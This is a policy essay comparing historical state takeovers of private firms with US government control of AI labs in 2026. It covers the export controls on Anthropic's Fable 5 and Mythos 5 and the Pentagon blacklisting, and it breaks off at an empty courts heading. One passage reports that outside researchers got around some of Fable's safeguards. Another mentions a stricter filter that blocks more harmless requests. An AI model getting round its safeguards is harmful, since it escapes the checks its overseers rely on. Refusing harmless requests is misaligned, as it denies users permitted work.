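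Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made the company stop trading altogether in 1833, but the company went on governing India on Britain's behalf. Its own Indian soldiers began a rebellion in 1857, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. The shareholders did well. The 1833 law had made Indian taxpayers fund their 10.5% dividend, and in 1874 the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock. The British state gained an empire, and Indians paid for both the empire and the shareholders' returns. A rough estimate, based on poor population figures, puts Indian deaths in the rebellion and the famines and epidemics it caused at 800,000 or more.

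### The American railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States took over its railways less than nine months after entering the First World War. Freight had piled up at the Atlantic ports, and empty cars were not getting back inland. Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* puts the shortage in November 1917 at about 158,000 cars. The companies had tried to run their lines as one system, but antitrust law hindered them, and the federal regulator had refused them higher rates. President Woodrow Wilson acted under a 1916 army funding law that let him take over transport in wartime. Federal control began on 28 December 1917 and ended on 1 March 1920, under the Transportation Act of 28 February, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*.

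The government rented the railways rather than buying them. Each company received a "standard return" equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The owners of a railway that had averaged $10 million a year got $10 million whether it now earned $12 million or $6 million. The government kept any excess and covered any shortfall, so taxpayers took on the owners' risk. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the system and raised freight rates by 25% in the South and West and 40% in the East. He also raised wages and extended the eight-hour day to all railway workers, and the railways ran at a substantial deficit.

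McAdoo and his successor both asked Congress for five more years of government control, and the unions wanted public ownership. Burns writes that the companies wanted their property back. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) finds that they were in no hurry, because the government had allowed higher rates than the regulator had. Both could be true if the owners liked the rates but feared that the rental would become permanent. The customers who paid those rates opposed an extension, and Congress sided with them. The owners got their railways back with worn track. Even so, Congress guaranteed the railways a 5.5% return for two years.

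### AT&T's bargain

The same government also ran the telephones for a year, although it had already made a peacetime bargain with AT&T, the largest telephone company. After AT&T's original patents expired, its market share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (2013). A new president, Theodore Vail, began buying rivals and accepted rate regulation. By 1913 AT&T faced an antitrust case and a postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who wanted the state to own the wires.

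On 19 December 1913, AT&T settled through a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the vice president who signed it. The company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies, and to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. Wilson called the offer "very gratifying" in a note to his attorney general (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

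These promises required little of AT&T. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T had to connect only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and the connection added ten cents to each call. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of lines elsewhere, which let the companies divide the country between them. Congress dropped the limit on purchases in 1921, and regulators then approved 271 of 274 acquisitions by 1934. By 1939 AT&T had 83% of the country's telephones and 98% of its long-distance wire.

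Pai calls this regulatory capture, in which a company comes to control the officials who are meant to oversee it. Janson and Yoo think the settlement slowed AT&T more than the settlement's critics believe, and they blame Burleson for much of the return to monopoly. After the government took over the telephone system on 31 July 1918, he told competing companies to merge and approved 34 consolidations in a year. The regulators later approved 271 mergers, about 21 a year, so Burleson seems to have moved faster, though these figures don't account for the size of the mergers. In both accounts, AT&T regained its dominance with officials' permission.

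The takeover was gentle. Vail went to Washington feeling that the government could do as it pleased with him, and told Burleson, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson guaranteed AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes and covered its losses. The Post Office didn't know how to run a telephone network, so Burleson kept the staff in their jobs, took Vail as an adviser and later handed operations to a board of industry executives. But he also raised rates, and the resulting anger helped return the wires to private control in July 1919.

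The Justice Department sued to break up AT&T in 1974. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T replied that a 1956 settlement had already approved its structure. The defence failed, and the company broke up in 1984, seventy years after the Kingsbury Commitment.

### Steel and the limits of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

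Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers did not claim that any act authorised him. Two laws allowed seizures under conditions that he had not met, and the lawyers called the procedure in one of them "much too cumbersome". In 1947 Congress had considered and voted down a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. Black held that the Constitution did not authorise the seizure either, because command of the armed forces does not let a president take private property at home to keep production going, and the duty to execute the laws implies that he does not make them.

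Justice Robert Jackson agreed and added the test that American courts still use. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorisation, because he has his own power plus everything Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. He has the least power when he acts against Congress's wishes, because he can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already legislated on seizures and Truman had ignored its procedures.

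Truman's lawyers also cited President Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a North American Aviation plant, which Jackson had defended as attorney general. Jackson now thought the cases quite different. North American had contracts to supply the government, its plant contained government machinery, its owners had all but consented, and Congress had authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders. An AI lab with military contracts looks more like North American than like the steel mills on the first of those points.

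*Youngstown* therefore protects a lab against a president who acts alone, but hardly at all against one who has Congress's support. Justice William Douglas added that only the branch of government that can pay for a seizure can authorise it, which matters for a company worth as much as Anthropic. But Congress's silence on AI might place a takeover in the zone of twilight, whereas Truman's seizure fell outside it. A lab would answer that older laws on requisitioning property already cover the case. Jackson did not expect judges to settle such questions for good, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

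Truman had seized the mills to keep production from being interrupted, but the owners got them back after eight weeks and the workers walked out at once. The strike lasted 53 days and ended on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### Atomic energy, which the state owned first

The American government did not have to take atomic energy from a private owner. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began under the army in 1942 and cost about $2 billion, nearly all of it public money. Private contractors did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory.

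The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the state's monopoly permanent and moved it from the army to a civilian commission. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. The Act banned private patents on atomic weapons and treated information about these weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Contractors continued to operate the plants.

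The state's monopoly on civilian nuclear energy lasted only eight years. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964, but the state kept the weapons. General Electric, which had taken over Hanford from DuPont, became one of the main builders of commercial reactors, so the contractors' gains came later and from a different market.

### Patterns and exceptions

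| Case | What prompted the state | How long it took | Who owned the assets | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Near-bankruptcy, then rebellion | 85 years | Shareholders, then the Crown | Company staff, under ministers from 1784 |
| Railways | War | 26 months, then returned | Shareholders | Existing managers, under a federal director |
| AT&T | Antitrust complaints, war, then a new antitrust case | 70 years | Shareholders | The company, except for one year under the Post Office |
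| Steel | A strike in wartime | 8 weeks, then returned | Shareholders | Company presidents, for the government |
| Atomic energy | War | State control from the start | The state | Private contractors |

Governments mostly prevailed over companies based in their own country, though this sometimes took decades and the public did not always benefit. Five British and American cases can't show how often states win, because the British and American governments were among the strongest in the world. Shah Alam lost to a foreign company with a better army. A country that relies on a foreign AI lab to run its public services is closer to his position than to Parliament's.

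War sped up government takeovers of private companies. The House approved the telephone takeover by 222 votes to 4, on the understanding that President Wilson would use the power only if a telegraph strike required it. He used it six days after signing the law. Postmaster General Burleson hoped to keep the wires permanently, but the law limited his control to the war. State control of atomic energy outlasted the Second World War because Congress wrote it into a peacetime law. The seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War was an exception, because it failed for lack of authorisation from Congress.

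States and powerful companies allied more often than they fought openly. The railways welcomed relief from competition, AT&T made promises in return for security, and British ministers lent the East India Company money before taking away its powers. Governments also found that they could gain control without buying anything. After the First World War, Congress refused to let the navy keep the country's radio stations. The navy then asked General Electric to set up a new company, the Radio Corporation of America, whose charter allowed only American citizens as officers and limited foreigners to 20% of the stock. Janson and Yoo describe the result as a government-approved monopoly. In atomic energy, by contrast, the state owned everything but depended on contractors to operate it.

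### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI firms have no army or territory, so their home governments can control them much more easily than Britain could control the East India Company. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, and ministers relied on the company's own employees to carry out their orders. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw its models with a single order.

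A government would find it harder to run an AI lab than to give it orders. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments operate networks best when the technology is stable, the risks are clear and the service needs little new investment. Telephones met none of these conditions in 1918, and frontier AI is even further from meeting them, since labs replace their models within months and need ever more computing power. The obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power to the state once its investment is sunk, also fits railways far better than AI models.

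Every takeover in the table also depended on people staying in their jobs. When the Crown absorbed the East India Company's European regiments, about 10,000 soldiers objected to the transfer and took their discharge. Many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, though the government still had the plants and the plutonium. A government that took over an AI lab would keep its data centres and model weights, but these would lose value much faster than plutonium if the researchers left.

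The Manhattan Project is nevertheless the most common comparison. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) includes it in one of four scenarios, in which fear of catastrophe leads the American government to monopolise computing power, algorithms and talent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024 and predicted that the core researchers would move to a secure site by 2026, 2027 or 2028. By early December 2026 the government had not publicly taken any such step.

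Those who expect a new Manhattan Project argue that advanced AI could decide a war, that a rival could steal a model's weights, and that a government will not leave their protection to private security. Critics reply that armies also depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, and that governments protect the last few secret steps of making a weapon while private firms supply the rest. Which side is right depends partly on whether a model is dangerous on its own or only after someone adds secret data and tools. Models that can find software flaws without these additions strengthen the case for tight control, but controlling access to them might be enough.

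Pavel and colleagues themselves doubt that governments can control AI as they control nuclear material, because they consider data and computing power widely available. They are right about running older models, but much less so about training the best ones, which takes huge clusters of advanced chips that few companies own. The bigger difference from 1942 is who paid. The Manhattan Project had one customer and no shareholders, while private investors have financed the AI labs, and businesses throughout the economy now use their products.

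In an emergency, the railways are therefore a more useful model than the atomic bomb. The government would rent the labs, keep their managers and promise to return the labs to their owners. But the terms used in 1918 would not work, because they based the rent on past operating income, and Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. Its owners would receive nothing for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars, so they would have much more reason to go to court than the railway owners had.

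## How a government gains authority over AI models it does not own

A government can take over many of an AI lab's decisions without renting or buying the lab. The mildest measure is requiring the lab to report what it is training, and the harshest is seizure. In between, officials can test a model before its release, decide who may use it or direct the lab's daily work.

| Measure | What the government gains | American example |
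|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of what labs are building | President Biden's AI order, 2023 |
| Testing before release | Early access, and time to prepare | President Trump's AI order, June 2026 |
| Licensing | A veto over who may use a model | Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| Direction of operations | Decisions about daily work and prices | The railways, 1917 to 1920 |
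| Ownership | The assets and the income from them | Nuclear materials plants, from 1946 |

Government ownership is hard nationalisation, and the other measures become soft nationalisation as they accumulate. A single reporting duty is ordinary regulation, but nobody has drawn an exact line between ordinary regulation and soft nationalisation.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a new Manhattan Project. He argued that once officials understood what superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would do to the balance of military power, fear would lead them to pull the leading labs into one government-led project. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two researchers on AI governance, replied that same year that soft nationalisation was more likely. In their view, the government wants only certain kinds of control, such as keeping models from China, and can get them without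 taking ownership. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including customer checks, limits on compute and security rules for staff, and expected officials to combine and tighten these as their worries grew.

Cheng and Katzke thought government ownership unlikely because American politicians favour private competition and the companies are enormous. Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion when they wrote. Some labs also belong to larger firms whose whole strategy depends on them. These obstacles would matter much less to a badly frightened government, which would probably find the money and the lawyers. Cheng and Katzke answer that ownership would add little to the control such a government would already have. The disagreement therefore depends on whether officials will come to need something they can't get by giving orders, such as one secure site where all the best researchers work together.

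Events up to December 2026 favour Cheng and Katzke. The government has tested, licensed and pressured the labs instead of taking them over, although Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028. He was right that security agencies would take a leading role. Cheng and Katzke expected control to build over several years, but the largest step took one evening, under a law that Congress had written for other technology. A forum essay from early 2025, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, came closer to predicting the government's methods. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay describes officials who follow the labs' progress informally and rely on broad export laws as a threat if a lab won't cooperate.

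In June 2026, Trump floated partial public ownership of AI companies and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A minority stake would bring the government money, but it would bring authority only if the shares carried enough votes.

### The instruments

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. When national defence requires it, the president can use the Act to make companies fill government orders first and to collect information about an industry. Biden relied on it for his executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the order required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results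 and details of their large computing clusters. This requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, but any president can still use the Act.

The Defense Production Act works best for things a company already sells. An agency could plausibly use it to demand that a lab serve the military first. It is much less clear whether the agency could make a lab retrain a model to remove its limits, because the lab doesn't offer that product. The Act does not authorise a takeover. It once included a power to requisition property, but Truman bypassed that power when he seized the steel mills, and Congress let it lapse in 1953.

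The government can act faster under export-control law. A 2018 act lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Officials normally write a general rule and invite comments on it, but they can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The usual reason is a risk that the technology will reach a hostile military or intelligence service. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The main limit is that the law applies only to exports, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as one.

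Voluntary testing needs only a lab's agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with several labs. A lab can refuse, and CAISI cannot block a release whatever its tests find. Labs agree partly because they want government contracts, permits and goodwill, and partly because other departments have stronger powers.

When a government buys AI, it can write its own terms into the contract. This works only if the lab wants the sale, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed. The government gains more leverage if a lab comes to rely on public money, but it also becomes more dependent on the lab.

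Security classification lets officials restrict information whose disclosure would damage national security. Outside atomic energy, they can normally classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't simply declare a lab's weights secret. But they can classify their own tests of a model. A lab might then be told that its model is too dangerous but not be free to dispute the evidence in public.

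### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order combines voluntary testing with classification. He had planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries that the order would make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

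The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Any model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

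The 30 days in the order run before a model's release to the trusted partners, although much of the coverage described them as a wait before public release. If a lab plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The order sets no further wait between the partners' access and the public's.

The order also rules out reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models, but a later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence under export law ten days after Trump signed the order without contradicting it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that an order "voluntary in form" still creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. A lab that stays out of the framework is still subject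 to all the compulsory powers.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that officials would not reveal what was in the framework, although the order had classified only the tests and the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting that week accepted the arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that the framework was still unpublished. There is a case for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer can't tune a model to score just below a line it doesn't know. Keeping the whole framework private is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot check whether officials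 treat rival companies alike.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trust between Anthropic and the security agencies was weakening before June. In April the company gave an early version of Mythos to twelve American partners, and later to about 40 more companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Officials then approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports this and includes a reply from a source close to Anthropic, who said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some accounts named, denied any link to China. The NSA was already pressing for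 emergency export controls before the next launch.

That launch came on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about every frontier lab's models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has not confirmed any of this, saying only that governments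 often ask for its advice on security risks. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the response he got.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. but left its older models running.

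Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to explain the decision and say whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. On 26 June Commerce again allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The same day, another AI developer limited the first release of its new models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

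Lutnick wrote that, in return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future models, and to report malicious activity (listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is more specific. The company will let government testers work alongside its staff to examine important new models and their safeguards before release. It will also set up teams for research the government wants and provide "a significant compute allocation" for that work. Anthropic also trained a stricter filter for Fable, which blocks more harmless requests too.

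By using its authority, the government also gained capabilities in the form of the research teams and the compute. How much it gained is uncertain, because Anthropic says its commitments partly continue work it was already doing.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule for items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the worry about foreign intelligence services reasonable, but finds no precedent for using that rule against every foreigner.

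The harder problem for export law is that Fable's users receive only its answers, while the weights stay on a server. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which outsiders collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own model on them. If enough answers can reproduce much of the technology, access gradually gives it away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Export rules on foreigners inside the United States already exempt object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the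 controlled source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some of Fable's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Fable's safeguards failed to block them, and the two sides disagree about whether the safeguards failed. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but did not renounce the theory behind them, so it could send another such letter.

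### Security, politics or misunderstanding

The government says it issued the order reluctantly, for security reasons. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious danger and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might exploit the models. The NSA's earlier alarm supports this explanation, as does the other developer's limited release, which suggests that officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

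The order's breadth is harder to explain, because Anthropic already kept its models from hostile countries and the order also shut out allies. "This was not well thought-out," said Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert at the University of California, in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Anthropic later tested weaker models already on the market and found that they could do what had alarmed officials.

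Others saw the order as political leverage. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of AI, and it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other labs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model had reached Mythos's level. Anyone who argues for a political motive also has to explain why the complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and why the government gave up its leverage after eighteen days without any published term requiring the company to change its position on military use.

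Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the affair a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. The settlement after joint testing fits this reading, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the company's safeguards were extremely strong. But the talks were still deadlocked days after Anthropic's experts reached Washington, so a lack of information can't have been the whole problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained to Axios about Anthropic's attitude, citing its "lack of seriousness".

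Officials most likely acted out of a real security fear and were unwilling to wait for Anthropic's evidence because of months of distrust. The public record doesn't rule out a political motive, and the intelligence that might settle the matter is secret. Whatever the motive, a government that can switch off one company's product under no published standard has leverage over the whole industry. One person familiar with the affair told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

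The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, based on outside assessment and with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic complied, but again called for a fair process set out in statute. Some cybersecurity executives reject licensing altogether, because criminals and foreign rivals would not wait for permission.

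### Stages and triggers of escalation

The Cairo Review's essay expects American control to tighten in stages:

1. *Visibility*: labs report on their models, large computing clusters and incidents, and submit to tests.
2. *Conditional permission*: the government has a say over some training runs and releases, and over who may use the riskiest capabilities.
3. *Operational integration*: labs do secret work in secure facilities, depend on defence contracts and give the state priority when it needs capacity.
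4. *Hard nationalisation*: the state takes ownership, but only if the earlier measures fail or a crisis intervenes.

The United States did not go through these stages in order in 2026. The June order belongs mainly to the visibility stage and the export letter to conditional permission, but the NSA was reportedly already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, a form of operational integration. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of powers a government can add than as a guide to the order in which it adds them.

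The Cairo Review names four events that could push the US government towards the third stage or beyond. A model might cross a recognised threshold of danger in hacking, biology, research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls it unsafe for general release. Officials might learn of a major advance too late to assess it. The military might come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and a right to overrule the supplier. A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, might also make private control look too risky.

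Mythos was an early case of the dangerous-model trigger, and the Pentagon's reliance on Claude in early 2026 was arguably a case of the military-dependence trigger. In both cases the government tried to tighten its control but did not resort to seizure. This supports the essay's main prediction, that labs will come to resemble defence contractors, privately owned but closely bound to the state. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if several triggers occurred at once.

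Amazon's role in June suggests that the cloud companies that host models may become unofficial regulators, since they can see problems early and officials listen to them. Every sudden American intervention also makes freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, more attractive to foreign customers, because Washington cannot switch those off. A government that intervenes too often may therefore end up controlling a smaller share of the world's AI.

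### Why seizure costs so much more

The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic's market value would make that payment enormous. The owners would contest both the price and the legality of the seizure. Lutnick's letter took no property and still led to a lawsuit within eleven days. A takeover would also raise questions about patents, competition law and liability for what the models did afterward. For a lab such as Google DeepMind, officials would first have to decide which parts of Google belong to the lab.

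The other major drawback of seizing a lab is that staff might resign. An essay by jhallard makes this argument about American labs, and The Cairo Review describes the same danger in China. Many researchers at American labs are foreign. Rozenshtein notes that strict controls on weights could bar some of the people needed to fix a model, and a seized lab that required security clearances would probably lose many of the same people permanently.

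Some still favor nationalization despite these costs. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. The danger of AI is a weaker reason for public ownership after June, when the government used orders to take two models out of use in an evening without buying a share. Such orders do much less about the oligarchs' wealth. Anthropic's owners kept all their shares, and a government that wants part of that wealth has to tax it, buy shares or seize them.

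## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

The June export order was the US government's second move against Anthropic in 2026. The first began as a contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allowed, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The government then tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every business that sold to the military. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government broke the law.

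### The two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two cases, sets out the history that both sides accept in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had already received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, which Anthropic's terms let them use to analyse foreign intelligence and even to help with offensive hacking. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

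In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address.

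The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore about who would decide which uses were allowed. "All lawful uses" lets the government interpret the law, which can also change, while a named restriction applies even to uses the law allows. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders offered in December to let the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael took this as a claim to approve military operations.

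### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

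At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

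OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreement's reported "safety layer" "safety theater". Sam Altman publicly promised to refuse mass surveillance, so OpenAI also claimed to have a limit, but a chief executive's promise is far easier to abandon than a contract.

The Pentagon did the paperwork after the posts. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March explaining why Anthropic was a risk, Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

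### What the designation does

In American procurement law, a *supply-chain risk* is the danger that someone will tamper with a product the government relies on. Congress gave the Pentagon power to act against such risks in 2010 because it feared that a global industry could bring hidden malicious code into military systems. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons, whether the supplier sells to the Pentagon directly or through another contractor. It defines the risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

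Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls its use on Anthropic unprecedented. Normally the government must give a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it. The 2010 law omits those steps, probably because Congress was thinking of foreign enemies with no constitutional right to them. Instead, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain that finding to Congress. Using the law on a domestic company therefore lets the government bar it much faster than usual.

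Even so, Hegseth's post went further than the 2010 law allows. The law gives him no say over other agencies' purchases or over a contractor's unrelated business. Read literally, the post covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the cloud companies Anthropic depends on, because they also sell to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for that part, but he had not withdrawn it by late August.

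Hegseth also excluded Anthropic under a separate 2018 act, which covers risks from "any person", not only from an adversary. Companies have to challenge such an exclusion directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore brought two cases on 9 March, and the courts ruled in opposite ways.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
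| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspended the measures | 8 April: court left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

### The courts' rulings

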